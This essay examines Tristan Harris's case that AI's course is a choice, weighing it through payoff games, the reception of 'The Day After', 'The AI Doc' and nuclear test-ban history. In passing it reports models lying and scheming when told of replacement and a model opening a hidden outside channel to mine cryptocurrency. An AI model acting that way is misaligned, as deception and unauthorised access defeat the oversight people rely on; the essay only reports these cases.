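# Tristan Harris against AI inevitability: shared clarity, "The Day After" and precedents for restraint

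## Harris's argument that AI's course is a choice

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns over the social effects of digital products. Since 2023 he has argued that AI continues on its present course largely because people believe nobody can change it. This belief, called inevitability, is that companies will build and release AI much as they do now, whatever anyone chooses. Harris uses the word "clarity" for a widely shared understanding that this course is unacceptable, and he thinks it would let people choose a different one. He cites as evidence the reception of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and several cases in which governments limited or gave up a technology.

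Harris came to AI through his work on social media. On the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he recalled how Google bought his startup, Apture, and how in 2013 he circulated a slide deck of more than 130 pages inside Google about its moral responsibility for its effect on people's attention. He stayed on as a design ethicist, and the 2020 Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* later made him widely known. In January 2023 acquaintances at AI laboratories called and told him that a jump in capabilities was coming and that the race between the companies had gotten out of control. He and his co-founder Aza Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field and based a talk on what they heard, "The AI Dilemma", which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Harris tells this story in Making Sense's *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (2026), a conversation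 with the podcaster Sam Harris transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). He was still making his case in September 2026, when he discussed a "race to recklessness" on Fox News Radio's *Extra* (2026).

### The possible and the probable

In *The Narrow Path*, the edited text of an April 2025 TED talk, Harris (2025) begins by distinguishing what a technology makes possible from what it makes probable. Social media made it possible for everyone to have a voice, but its probable effects depended on how the companies earned their money. A business that depends on attention will reward whatever holds it, such as endless scrolling, outrage and division. The general direction was predictable even without the details. On *Making Sense*, Harris quotes the investor Charlie Munger, "If you show me the incentives, I'll show you the outcome." Harris considers social media a forecast that came entirely true.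 However, he is judging his own forecast, and in the talk he asserts, but does not show, that engagement-driven design caused anxiety and depression. Predicting a technology's effects from the incentives behind it is still reasonable, and the method does not depend on that example.

AI's possible benefits are enormous, because an advance in general intelligence speeds up every science at once, whereas an advance in rocketry does nothing for medicine. The probable outcome, Harris argues, depends on who holds the power. If society spreads it widely through open models and light regulation, which he calls "Let It Rip", he expects chaos, including deepfakes, fraud, attacks on infrastructure and amateurs doing dangerous biology. If society confines it to a few trusted companies and states ("Lock It Down"), he expects dystopia, meaning surveillance and an unprecedented concentration of wealth and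 power. He calls the course between these outcomes the narrow path, on which power comes with matching responsibility at every level. This is a criterion more than a plan, as he admits when he speaks of coordinating to find another path "even if we don't know what it is yet".

Both outcomes assume that somebody controls the technology, which Harris doubts. By the time of the talk, researchers had caught leading models lying and scheming when told they would be replaced, and he thinks the companies are cutting corners on the work that might fix this. He and Raskin discuss why in Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025). A company launches an impressive model, uses it to draw users, uses the users to raise capital, spends the capital on chips and researchers, and trains the next model. They say profit alone would not explain this behavior, because lawsuits and scandals would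 deter a company that wanted only profit, but seem acceptable to one seeking dominance over all intellectual labor.

### Inevitable or difficult

Many people dislike this prospect, but Harris says it continues because many of them think it is inevitable. He counters with a thought experiment. If no one on Earth wanted AI to arrive in this way, the laws of physics would not push it into society anyway. It is therefore accurate to call the present course difficult to change, but calling it inevitable stops people from looking for alternatives.

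The thought experiment proves less than Harris wants. It refutes only the idea that AI's course is fixed in the way an eclipse is, which hardly anyone believes. People usually mean that no single company or country can change the outcome by its own choice, and this can be true even when everybody would prefer a different outcome. A bank run is an example, since it does not follow from the laws of physics either. Harris's argument therefore also depends on the claim that belief in inevitability is itself one of the causes of the race.

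Harris describes two ways in which the belief that AI's course is inevitable makes itself true. First, a builder who thinks "if I don't build it, someone else will" has no reason to hold back, and when every builder thinks this, they all build. In an interview for Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, Harris says this is how the leading laboratories came about. By his account, Elon Musk did not trust Google with the technology and helped start OpenAI, Dario Amodei and others did not trust OpenAI to be safe and left to start Anthropic, and each new attempt to be the responsible builder added a competitor to the race. Second, the belief gives builders what Harris calls, on Making Sense, an "ethical off-ramp". Someone who builds a disastrous machine but believes it would have come anyway can think he has done nothing wrong, and so doesn't feel the guilt that might have held him back.

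People who do not share Harris's alarm can still agree that AI's course is a choice. Farrar (2026), in *Harvard Expert*, reports that Alexander Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also holds that governments should not passively accept AI as inevitable. The interview's headline is a recommendation to regulate AI like any other technology. The philosopher Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, writes that self-fulfilling predictions come true only when people believe them and act accordingly. But she is also suspicious of predictions of doom. She argues that an executive who warns that his product may destroy humanity is often asking for more power by promising to control it. Harris has no product to sell, but much of his evidence comes from insiders at the laboratories, so her question about who gains from a frightening forecast applies to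 him too.

### Why private worry is not enough

Harris wants the dangers of AI to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about them, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. He does not think that frightening people one at a time will work. On *Making Sense* he compares private concern about AI to the early days of COVID, when someone who saw what was coming lived among people who behaved as if nothing would change. Such a person may be quite certain and still do nothing, because acting makes sense only if others act too. Harris hopes that the documentary *The AI Doc*, which opened in March 2026, will create this common knowledge. By his slogan "clarity generates agency", he means that shared knowledge makes people able to act.

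A simple example shows when this should succeed. Two builders, A and B, must each decide whether to race or hold back without seeing the other's decision. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, and a builder that holds back alone gets 0. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. The outcome depends on the payoff to a builder that races alone, labeled T in the table. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

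| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, T |
| **A races** | T, 0 | 2, 2 |

If T is 3, winning alone is decent, though worse than a world in which nobody raced. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and races if it does not. Suppose a builder thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back brings it 4*p* on average. Racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better when 4*p* exceeds *p* + 2, which happens when *p* is greater than two-thirds. A builder that is 60 percent sure of its rival's restraint will therefore race, while one that is 70 percent sure will hold back, even though both want the same things. In this game, both builders may privately think the race is mad and still race, each taking the other's racing as proof that it was right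 to do so. A public change of mind could stop them even if nothing else changed.

If T is instead 5, racing brings 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back, whatever the value of *p*. Even a builder that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing, 5 against 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. Trust doesn't help here, so the payoffs have to change, for instance through a penalty of 2 on the lone racer, which brings T back down to 3. That only returns the builders to the assurance game, where each still needs two-thirds confidence that the other will hold back.

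Clarity can therefore encourage restraint by raising trust or by showing that the prize is worth less than it seemed. If builders come to believe that the winner of the race could not control what it had won, T falls just as it would under a penalty. The effect depends on what they become clear about, however. Suppose both builders learn that a general race ends worse than they thought, so that racing together brings 1 each instead of 2. In the assurance game, the confidence each needs that the other will hold back then drops from two-thirds to one-half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same discovery changes neither builder's choice, because each still does better by racing, whatever the other does.

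Harris tends to describe the second game but propose a remedy for the first. Talking to Hagens on The Great Simplification, he speaks of "that old prisoner's dilemma" logic driving everyone toward a cliff, and later proposes that everyone should know that everyone knows about the cliff. But knowing that a rival is afraid doesn't mean knowing that the rival will stop. His remedy fits the problem he describes only if clarity also lowers the value of winning, and in effect he tries to lower it when he answers the objection about China.

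### The case for inevitability

In the talk Harris concedes that AI is "much harder to solve" than the earlier problems he cites, and on Making Sense he explains why he thinks it is harder than nuclear war. An American leader could assume, without being told, that his Soviet counterpart did not want everyone to die, which gave the two sides a minimum of trust to build on. Harris is not sure the same holds for everyone now building AI. He suspects that some of them have half accepted catastrophe, as long as they get there first and the machine that replaces humanity speaks their language or carries their name. As he puts it, "The end of the world has your logo on it." For such a person T stays high even when winning means disaster, and clarity about the danger does not lower it. The diagnosis is speculative. Harris supports it with a remark he attributes to Musk, about preferring to be around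 to see it happen, and with his own reading of other people's subconscious minds. If he is right about even a few builders, however, persuading builders will not be enough, and Harris himself concludes that the pressure has to come from the rest of the world's eight billion people.

In the same conversation, Sam Harris raises a stronger objection, rivalry with China, which doesn't depend on anyone being mad. He argues that if the first country to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) gains a decisive lead, a two-month head start might amount to winning the world, and no democracy can let an authoritarian state have that head start. In the terms of the example, T is very large and the payoff for restraining alone is far below zero.

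The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a more general version of the argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which people can obstruct but cannot keep from reaching the valley floor. They argue that technologies appear as soon as their prerequisites do, which is why lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. In their view, restraint works on technologies that have good substitutes. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but they had no substitute for nuclear weapons, so several built them despite international efforts to stop the spread. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years. The founders don't count human cloning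 as an exception, because it would take decades to give anyone an edge and has been feasible for only about a generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied to the Mechanize founders section by section in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them to move goods. He also notes that the founders narrow their thesis from all technologies to those with a decisive advantage, and objects that the narrower thesis cannot be disproved, since any technology people manage to forgo will turn out not to have been decisive. That is a good point, and the cloning example supports it. His other charge, that people who believed in inevitability would not need to recruit engineers, is weaker, because Barnett and colleagues say openly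 that the timing is still a choice and that they would like it to be early.

But the admission that barriers can delay a technology matters more than either side recognizes, because delay may be all Harris needs. He told *The Diary of a CEO*, in the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, that he expects artificial general intelligence to arrive. In the Center for Humane Technology episode, he explains that he wants people to refuse superintelligence that nobody knows how to control, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A fifteen-year barrier would satisfy him if researchers learned what they needed to in that time, even though the technology would eventually arrive. The Mechanize founders would still object to the delay, above all because medical cures would come late. Harris answers that the benefits and risks are unequal, because a cancer drug cannot stop an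 engineered plague, but a plague can end the world that needs the drug.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, see prominent debates about AI's future more as subjective, philosophical disagreements about how technology changes than as objective, material ones. Much of this exchange fits their description, but whether states have ever held back from something that promised a fast and decisive advantage is a factual question that historical evidence can help answer.

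Harris responds to the objection about China by arguing that a country that wins the race to an AI it cannot control has lost to the AI. The United States beat China to social media, he says on Making Sense, but came out weaker because it never learned to govern the technology. He adds that the Chinese Communist Party values control above everything and has its own reasons to fear an uncontrollable system, and he points to the 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi on keeping AI out of nuclear command. That understanding required little of either side, and Harris grants that both countries have a history of promising cooperation while secretly defecting. His reply is strongest if loss of control is likely and both governments believe it is. If either government believes it can keep control, T (the payoff for defecting) goes back up and the objection stands.

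### What Harris asks for

Harris made his proposals partly in the TED talk and partly in the 2026 interviews. He wants a "red line phone" between the United States and China, modeled on the nuclear hotline, over which the two leaderships would share evidence of dangerous behavior in AI systems. His usual example, as he tells it on Making Sense, is a model at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened a hidden channel to the outside during training and began to mine cryptocurrency. He thinks that if leaders and investors all knew of such incidents, they would change course even without a treaty, which is the optimistic reading of the assurance game. Over the phone, each government would learn what frightens the other, but not what the other is building.

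He also wants a ban, with prison terms, on closed-loop recursive self-improvement, in which someone presses a button and an AI system repeatedly runs its own experiments and rewrites itself without human involvement. Of his proposals, this comes closest to the penalty on the lone racer, though he says it would still require trust. The line may be hard to draw in practice because humans can be removed from the process gradually. In November 2025 he estimated that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of the code at the laboratories.

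Domestically, Harris wants the law to treat AI as a product, with a duty of care and liability for foreseeable harm, and not as a legal person with a right to free speech. But if, as he argues, companies consider lawsuits trivial compared with what they could gain from AI, ordinary damages will not slow the race, though they may well make chatbots safer for teenagers. Whistleblower protection, which California enacted for employees of AI companies in 2025, costs less and may do more, because insiders who can speak without losing their livelihoods are one of the few ways outsiders can find out whether a company is keeping its word.

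In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more sweeping bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is still before Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, in the magazine Reason (November 2026), Casar has since called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. That ban is much closer to what Harris proposes. Either one would change the incentives of American builders but not those of Chinese builders, and Harris accepts, in his conversation with Hagens on The Great Simplification, that national laws cannot end the competition without some agreement between countries.

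## "The Day After" and the attempt to repeat its effect for AI

*The Day After* is a television film about ordinary people in and around Kansas City during a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. A crisis over Germany grows in the background while a farming family prepares for a wedding and a doctor goes to work. Then the missiles arrive, and most of the characters die, some in the blasts and others slowly from radiation. ABC broadcast the film on November 20, 1983. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception, puts the audience at about 100 million, tens of millions more than anyone had expected. In a live debate afterward, Ted Koppel questioned the astronomer Carl Sagan, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the conservative editor William F. Buckley and three others. The studio audience questioned them for the last half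 hour.

Harris and Aza Raskin have wanted "a Day After for AI" ever since they gave their talk "The AI Dilemma" in 2023, Raskin recalls in Center for Humane Technology's March 2026 podcast episode *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*. By their account, *The Day After* made a vast audience face what nuclear war would mean. President Ronald Reagan watched it too, became depressed, and stopped thinking that the United States could win such a war. Over the next few years he and his Soviet counterparts began to discuss disarmament, and in 1987 they signed the first agreement to cut their nuclear arsenals. Harris grants that the film "wasn't the magic bullet that solved everything" and claims only that it nudged the world in a better direction.

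Harris uses the story as his main historical evidence that clarity generates agency, but some of its details are wrong. He calls the broadcast the most watched television event in human history, though its record was for a television film. By Overpeck's figures, the last episode of the comedy series *MASH* drew nearly 106 million viewers that same year. On Making Sense, in the conversation that The Singju Post transcribed, Harris also repeats a story that the White House sent a note to the film's director, Nicholas Meyer. The note supposedly credited the film with helping to make possible the 1986 Reykjavik summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. In other versions, it was a telegram from Reagan himself. Meyer said in a 2010 interview that the telegram was a myth and that the sentiment came from a letter a friend had written him.

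### What Reagan took from the film

Reagan watched the film on tape at Camp David on October 10, 1983, nearly six weeks before the public saw it. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he calls it "powerfully done" and writes that it left him "greatly depressed". Raskin quotes the last two words correctly but then has Reagan resolving to do "all we can to see that we never have nuclear war". Reagan wrote that the country had to do "all we can to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Raskin changes the meaning by leaving out the deterrent, an arsenal strong enough to keep the other side from attacking. Reagan had been building up America's arsenal since he took office, and he took his fright at the film as a reason to continue.

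By November 18, two days before the broadcast, Reagan was thinking about how to use the film. His *Diary Entry* (1983) for that date dismisses it as "anti-nuke" propaganda and adds that "we're going to take it over", by presenting it as proof that his policy was right. His administration followed through when Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC immediately after the film and said that American policy had rested for decades on the idea that nuclear war was unacceptable. Two days later Reagan told reporters that the film hadn't said anything people didn't already know. *A chance for a propaganda coup?* (Hänni, 2016) describes a public affairs campaign that the administration coordinated with private conservative groups. The campaign moved the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to how to prevent one, which made it easier to argue for a strong military.

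The November 18 entry also contains some of the best evidence that Reagan was changing. He had talked with Shultz about gathering a few experts on the Soviet Union to help open channels to Moscow. He thought the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them no one in Washington intended to do it. That day he was also briefed on the American plan for nuclear war, which he called "a most sobering experience". Craig (2023), in *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War*, quotes Reagan's later remark that the events in the briefing paralleled those in the ABC movie. Craig, who has written a book about the film, thinks Reagan had long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but his staff kept this quiet. In Craig's view, the film and the other shocks of that autumn made Reagan act on that wish. By early 1984 his speeches about the Soviet Union had become much more conciliatory.

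This account of Reagan's state of mind is plausible, but the film's influence is hard to isolate. Reagan had requested the briefing in October 1981, and the Joint Chiefs had spent two years preparing it, so he would have heard it even if ABC had not made the film. Earlier in November, NATO had run a war game called Able Archer. According to the two books discussed in the Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review*, the Soviets thought the war game was cover for a real first strike and nearly launched an attack of their own. Reagan's horror of nuclear war was also much older than the film. The Hoover Institution traces it to a pacifist period in his college years, and notes that almost none of his advisers thought his goal was achievable.

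Reagan's memoir gives Harris some support. In Overpeck's account of the memoir, the film showed Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war. But he responded by speeding up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down incoming missiles, and he kept insisting that new American missiles go to Europe. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable impact on Reagan's foreign policy.

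The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. These included the Pershing II missiles that the United States began sending to West Germany within days of the broadcast, which complicates Harris's story. Reagan believed that deploying them would push the Soviets back into negotiations. A supporter of deterrence can therefore argue that the deployment brought the Soviets back and that the two sides then traded the weapons away. Neither account shows how an American television film would have persuaded the Soviet Union to agree. The two governments did not resume arms talks for more than a year after the broadcast, and Gorbachev came to power only in 1985. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

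Historians differ over how much credit to give the film, and the more cautious view fits the evidence better. Luc-André Brunet takes that view in The Open University's *Can anybody hear us?* (2023). He thinks it is an exaggeration to say the film altered the Cold War's course, but counts it as one of many causes of Reagan's change of approach. In *The Power of Movies, Then and Now* (2024), Intondi gives the film more credit, but he also credits the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals, and its huge march in New York in June 1982.

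Even if the film strongly affected Reagan, that would not be enough to support Harris's argument, because Reagan watched it on tape at Camp David before a hundred million people saw it together. Any effect from that private viewing is closer to the result of lobbying than of common knowledge. Harris might answer that Reagan paid attention only because he knew how many people were about to see the film and how many had already marched against nuclear weapons. That is possible, but it gives the anti-nuclear movement much of the credit.

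Meyer now tells the story much as Harris does. In *Twelve Words That Changed My Life*, he recalls reporters telling him the morning after the broadcast that a survey showed he had changed nobody's mind about whether nuclear war was winnable. He writes that it turned out he had changed one person's mind, the president's. He also writes that Reagan signed the treaty in Iceland, but the Reykjavik summit ended without an agreement, and the two leaders signed it in Washington fourteen months later.

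### What the film did to its audience

The reporters were right about the public. ABC had announced the date well in advance, which allowed Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, to run random nationwide telephone surveys before and after the broadcast on the same evening. They also examined what people sent to the White House, Congress, ABC, counseling services and antinuclear groups. They found no transformation in views on armaments or nuclear war and no new antinuclear crusade. The one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan, of the kind presidents often get in a crisis. Shultz's appearance straight after the film may have contributed, but a survey of this design cannot separate the film's effect from that of what followed it.

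Surveys on a single evening would miss a slower change. The social psychologist Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the wider research, including follow-ups weeks and months later. For a few weeks people thought about nuclear war more often. They also expected it to be worse than before, with fewer survivors, less food and medical care, and less chance of rebuilding the country. But more than a dozen reports, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole nation, found no effect on what people wanted the government to do. Fiske also found no general change in trust in leaders' handling of war and peace, so the rally toward Reagan was probably brief or slight.

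Two of the researchers she cites, Schofield and Pavelchak, compared people who had watched the film with people who had not. Both groups thought about nuclear war more afterward and felt more hopeless about it. The likely cause was the weeks of news coverage and argument around the film, since people who never saw it changed in the same way.

Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, found a difference between students who watched the film and those who did not. He tested 63 undergraduates before and after the film and gave questionnaires to another 316 students who had not seen it. He had expected the film to make viewers less willing to act, because it would scare them without showing a way out. Instead, viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while the students who hadn't watched became more favorable toward nuclear warfare. He suggests that the publicity made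 everyone think about the subject, and that those who had not seen the film thought about it less darkly. The sample was small, and Steyaert notes that most similar studies did not get this result.

Fiske gives two reasons why such a famous film moved opinion so little. About 77 percent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear arms, which left few people to convert. The film also didn't address policy or whether political action could work. This second reason matters more for Harris. Fiske found that antinuclear activists held much the same opinions as everybody else, but thought about nuclear war far more often and believed that citizens could help prevent it. The film made people think about nuclear war more for a while, but had essentially no effect on their belief that they could do anything about it.

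This evidence fits half of Harris's argument but not his slogan. The people who acted were the ones who thought disaster was preventable, as he would predict, although these studies cannot show whether the belief led to the action or the reverse. But around 100 million Americans saw nuclear war as clearly as television could show it, on one night, and did not come away feeling more able to stop it.

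The film had a larger effect on what people talked about. Freeze groups obtained advance copies, organized viewing parties and wrote manuals for members who might have to speak on local radio. Overpeck reports that members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programs around the time of the broadcast, and that more than 500 people held a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the film is set. In GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023), Craig remembers the ABC debate as a civilized argument that the experts could not settle, after which ordinary people stood up and asked the questions. Overpeck regards this as television doing one of its most important jobs in a democracy, but he also thinks the nuclear debate shaped the film and the reaction to it more than the film shaped the debate. Harris credits the film with having "crystallized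 a mass movement", but the movement had already filled Manhattan seventeen months earlier, and the screenwriter had used its literature in his research.

### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American theaters on March 27, 2026. Harris and Raskin appear in it, and they hope it will do for AI what they believe *The Day After* did for nuclear war. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, was expecting his first child, and he asks many of his interviewees whether this is a good time to have one. He begins with people who fear the technology could end humanity. His wife then tells him to find hope, so he talks to the enthusiasts. Finally he questions three of the chief executives building it, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and is not reassured. Jonathan Wang, one of the producers, told the Center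 for Humane Technology that he wants audiences to reject the "lie" that AI's course is inevitable and to rally against it.

Another producer, Daniel Kwan, says AI could go wrong in so many ways that "you could make a million movies". Meyer did not have this difficulty, because nuclear war has one obvious worst case, which a director can put on screen and everyone can agree to avoid. Harris makes Kwan's point with examples. One person sees a data center go up on old farmland, another has a niece who cannot find work, and a third reads that a model has rewritten its own code. He thinks a film can gather all this into a single object that people can look at together.

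Perhaps it can, but people who look at the same object may still want different things done about it. One may want a planning rule, another help with jobs, and a third a treaty. In the two-builder example, shared alarm helps only if everyone also knows what would count as holding back. Before the film aired in 1983, the freeze campaign had already defined that in one word, "freeze".

The medium also makes a repeat harder. Meyer told *The New York Times* in 1983 that he would not have wanted to make a feature film, because he didn't want "to preach to the converted". He wanted to reach the viewer who was waiting for a rerun of *The Flying Nun*. His film reached more than half of American adults on one evening, at no charge, and the next day they could assume their neighbors had seen it. Raskin wants something similar for AI, a moment when "all mammals feel the same thing at the same time".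 A documentary in theaters draws people who choose to buy a ticket, on different days, and few of them can assume their neighbors have seen it.

The film's makers offer anecdotes as evidence that it works. Raskin has watched people come out of the theater surprised at how moved they were. Ted Tremper, also a producer, says his 78-year-old father, who has never owned a laptop, could explain afterward how the technology works and where he thinks it is going. A survey like the one Crossen and colleagues ran would be much better evidence. Judging by Fiske's review, it should ask viewers both whether they are worried about AI and whether they now think they can do anything about it.

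Critics also complain that the film helps the companies it questions. Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices* reports that five scholars at Dartmouth College discussed the film after a screening on May 28, 2026. They agreed that it included diverse voices, but thought it amplified the hype and anxiety that bring AI companies investment, contracts and users, when it could have dealt with harms already happening. Panelist Susan Brison asked how the film dealt with the wealth inequality that the AI race is making worse.

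Tremper had partly answered the panel's objection before the release. He said that oil, leaded gasoline and asbestos companies hid the dangers of their products, whereas the heads of AI companies say openly that theirs could be catastrophic, even if they are also hyping it. This is a reasonable defense of putting them on screen, but a sincere warning can still be good for business. Reagan's response to *The Day After* shows how this might happen. He accepted that nuclear war would be as terrible as the film made it look, and concluded that America should keep doing what it was doing. A company or a government can likewise watch *The AI Doc*, agree that AI is terribly dangerous, and decide that it had better build the technology before others do.

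The panel and Harris do agree that AI's course is not inevitable. David Kraemer, who chairs Dartmouth's cognitive science program, objected to the feeling that AI has "just sort of fallen out of the sky" and that nobody can do anything about it.

### Worry without agreement

Making people more afraid of AI may achieve little. Where people already fear it, another frightening film would have few left to persuade, as "The Day After" did in 1983.

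Harris could reply that he wants people to know that others share their worry, not just to worry in private. People can also worry without acting. Fiske's typical citizen in the 1980s called nuclear war terrifying when asked, but seldom thought about it and did nothing. Harris may therefore be right that something is missing, even when many people are concerned.

Trust in the other side was missing in the early 1980s. In the polls Overpeck cites, as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze in 1982, but about as many suspected that the Soviet Union would not honor one. An AI developer that would gladly hold back but expects its rival to race is in the same position, and no film for American viewers could do much to change that. Soviet television did not show *The Day After* until May 1987, when negotiations on the missile treaty were well under way.

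The same difficulty would arise with AI. Even if most Americans wanted to slow down, Beijing would learn little from that about what Washington will do, and Washington would learn nothing about Beijing. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent inspectors to the other's missile sites to count the weapons and watch their destruction, so neither had to rely on public feeling or the other's word.

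## Nuclear tests and the ozone layer: limits on harm already under way

In his TED talk, Harris says that a race to test nuclear weapons could have looked inevitable, but "once the harmful side effects of testing were made clear" nations signed a test ban treaty and people built a system to monitor it. He merges two treaties signed 33 years apart. Alarm about side effects led to the 1963 treaty, which left underground tests legal and created no monitoring system. The 1996 treaty did create one but has never come into force.

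### Fallout and the 1963 treaty

The side effect was fallout, the radioactive debris that wind spreads after a nuclear explosion in the open air. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the force its designers expected and dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Scientists then traced strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium, from grass to milk to children's bones. In St. Louis, researchers asked parents to send in baby teeth and found more strontium-90 in them as testing went on. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling took the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

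Harris is right that evidence of harm turned people against testing before governments acted, but nine years passed between Bikini and the treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in 1958 and stopped testing while they talked, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, still the record for a single year.

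Verification was the main obstacle. Aircraft could collect debris from an open-air explosion without entering the country responsible, but a small underground explosion looked much like an earthquake on the seismometers of the time. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, but the Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, into trying harder to agree on a test ban. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, while Kennedy asked for eight to ten and later for seven. They never agreed on a number, so they left underground tests out of the agreement, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks. The Americans and British had already proposed this narrower ban in August 1962, but the crisis made the leaders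 more willing to sign it.

The three governments signed the treaty on August 5, 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. More than a hundred countries later joined. France and China refused and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The table gives approximate totals for all countries and counts simultaneous explosions as one test.

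| Period | Tests | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1962 | 550 | 31 |
| 1963–1996 | 1,500 | 44 |
| 1997–2026 | 10 | less than 1 |

Fallout dropped sharply after 1963, but the average pace of testing rose, and the race that Harris describes did not stop for another three decades. Underground testing was a good substitute because the nuclear powers could go on developing weapons without contaminating milk, and the public lost interest once the harm was out of sight. Clarity came first in this case and helps explain why governments acted at all, but what they gave up depended on what they could verify and what they could do instead.

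### The comprehensive ban

Negotiations in Geneva on a treaty banning all nuclear explosions ended in August 1996 without the unanimity the rules required, according to Hall's history of the treaty, *30 years later* (2026). The treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September. President Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used in 1963, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

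The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can come into force only when 44 named countries, those with nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, while the United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran signed but did not ratify. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, partly because opponents thought other countries could hide small tests. Russia ratified it but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position.

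The monitoring network runs anyway, on a provisional basis. The plan calls for 337 stations and laboratories, and about 300 are working. Seismometers pick up shock waves in the ground, underwater microphones pick up sound in the oceans, and other sensors pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. Analysts compare arrival times at several stations to locate an explosion. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that the explosion was nuclear. The network detected North Korea's first test, in 2006, though it was below one kiloton.

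In remarks the Arms Control Association published as *The CTBT at 30* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, says the network works better than the negotiators expected. But it might miss a very small explosion, he says, or analysts might be unable to tell one from an earthquake or a chemical blast. The treaty provides for short-notice inspections in such cases, but they can't happen until it comes into force. In 2026 the United States accused China of a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020, and the seismic data are inconclusive.

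A country can also muffle a test by setting it off inside a large cavity. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, detonated chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated a muffled test. Kennedy and Khrushchev faced the same detection problem at much higher yields.

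The major powers' restraint now looks fragile. In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. That department does not test nuclear weapons, and later statements from the administration left it unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). In September Russia's foreign ministry said that Russia still observed its moratorium but that Trump's order directly threatened it (*Захарова*, from the state outlet RT, 2026). In November a Russian envoy said that tests might resume around the world and that Russia would respond if they did (Moscow 24, *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление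 ядерных испытаний в мире*, 2026).

These statements describe an assurance game, like the version of the two-builder example in which each side holds back as long as it expects the other to. A mistaken belief that a rival is cheating could lead countries to resume testing even if none of them wants to, which is why an unexplained tremor at Lop Nur matters so much.

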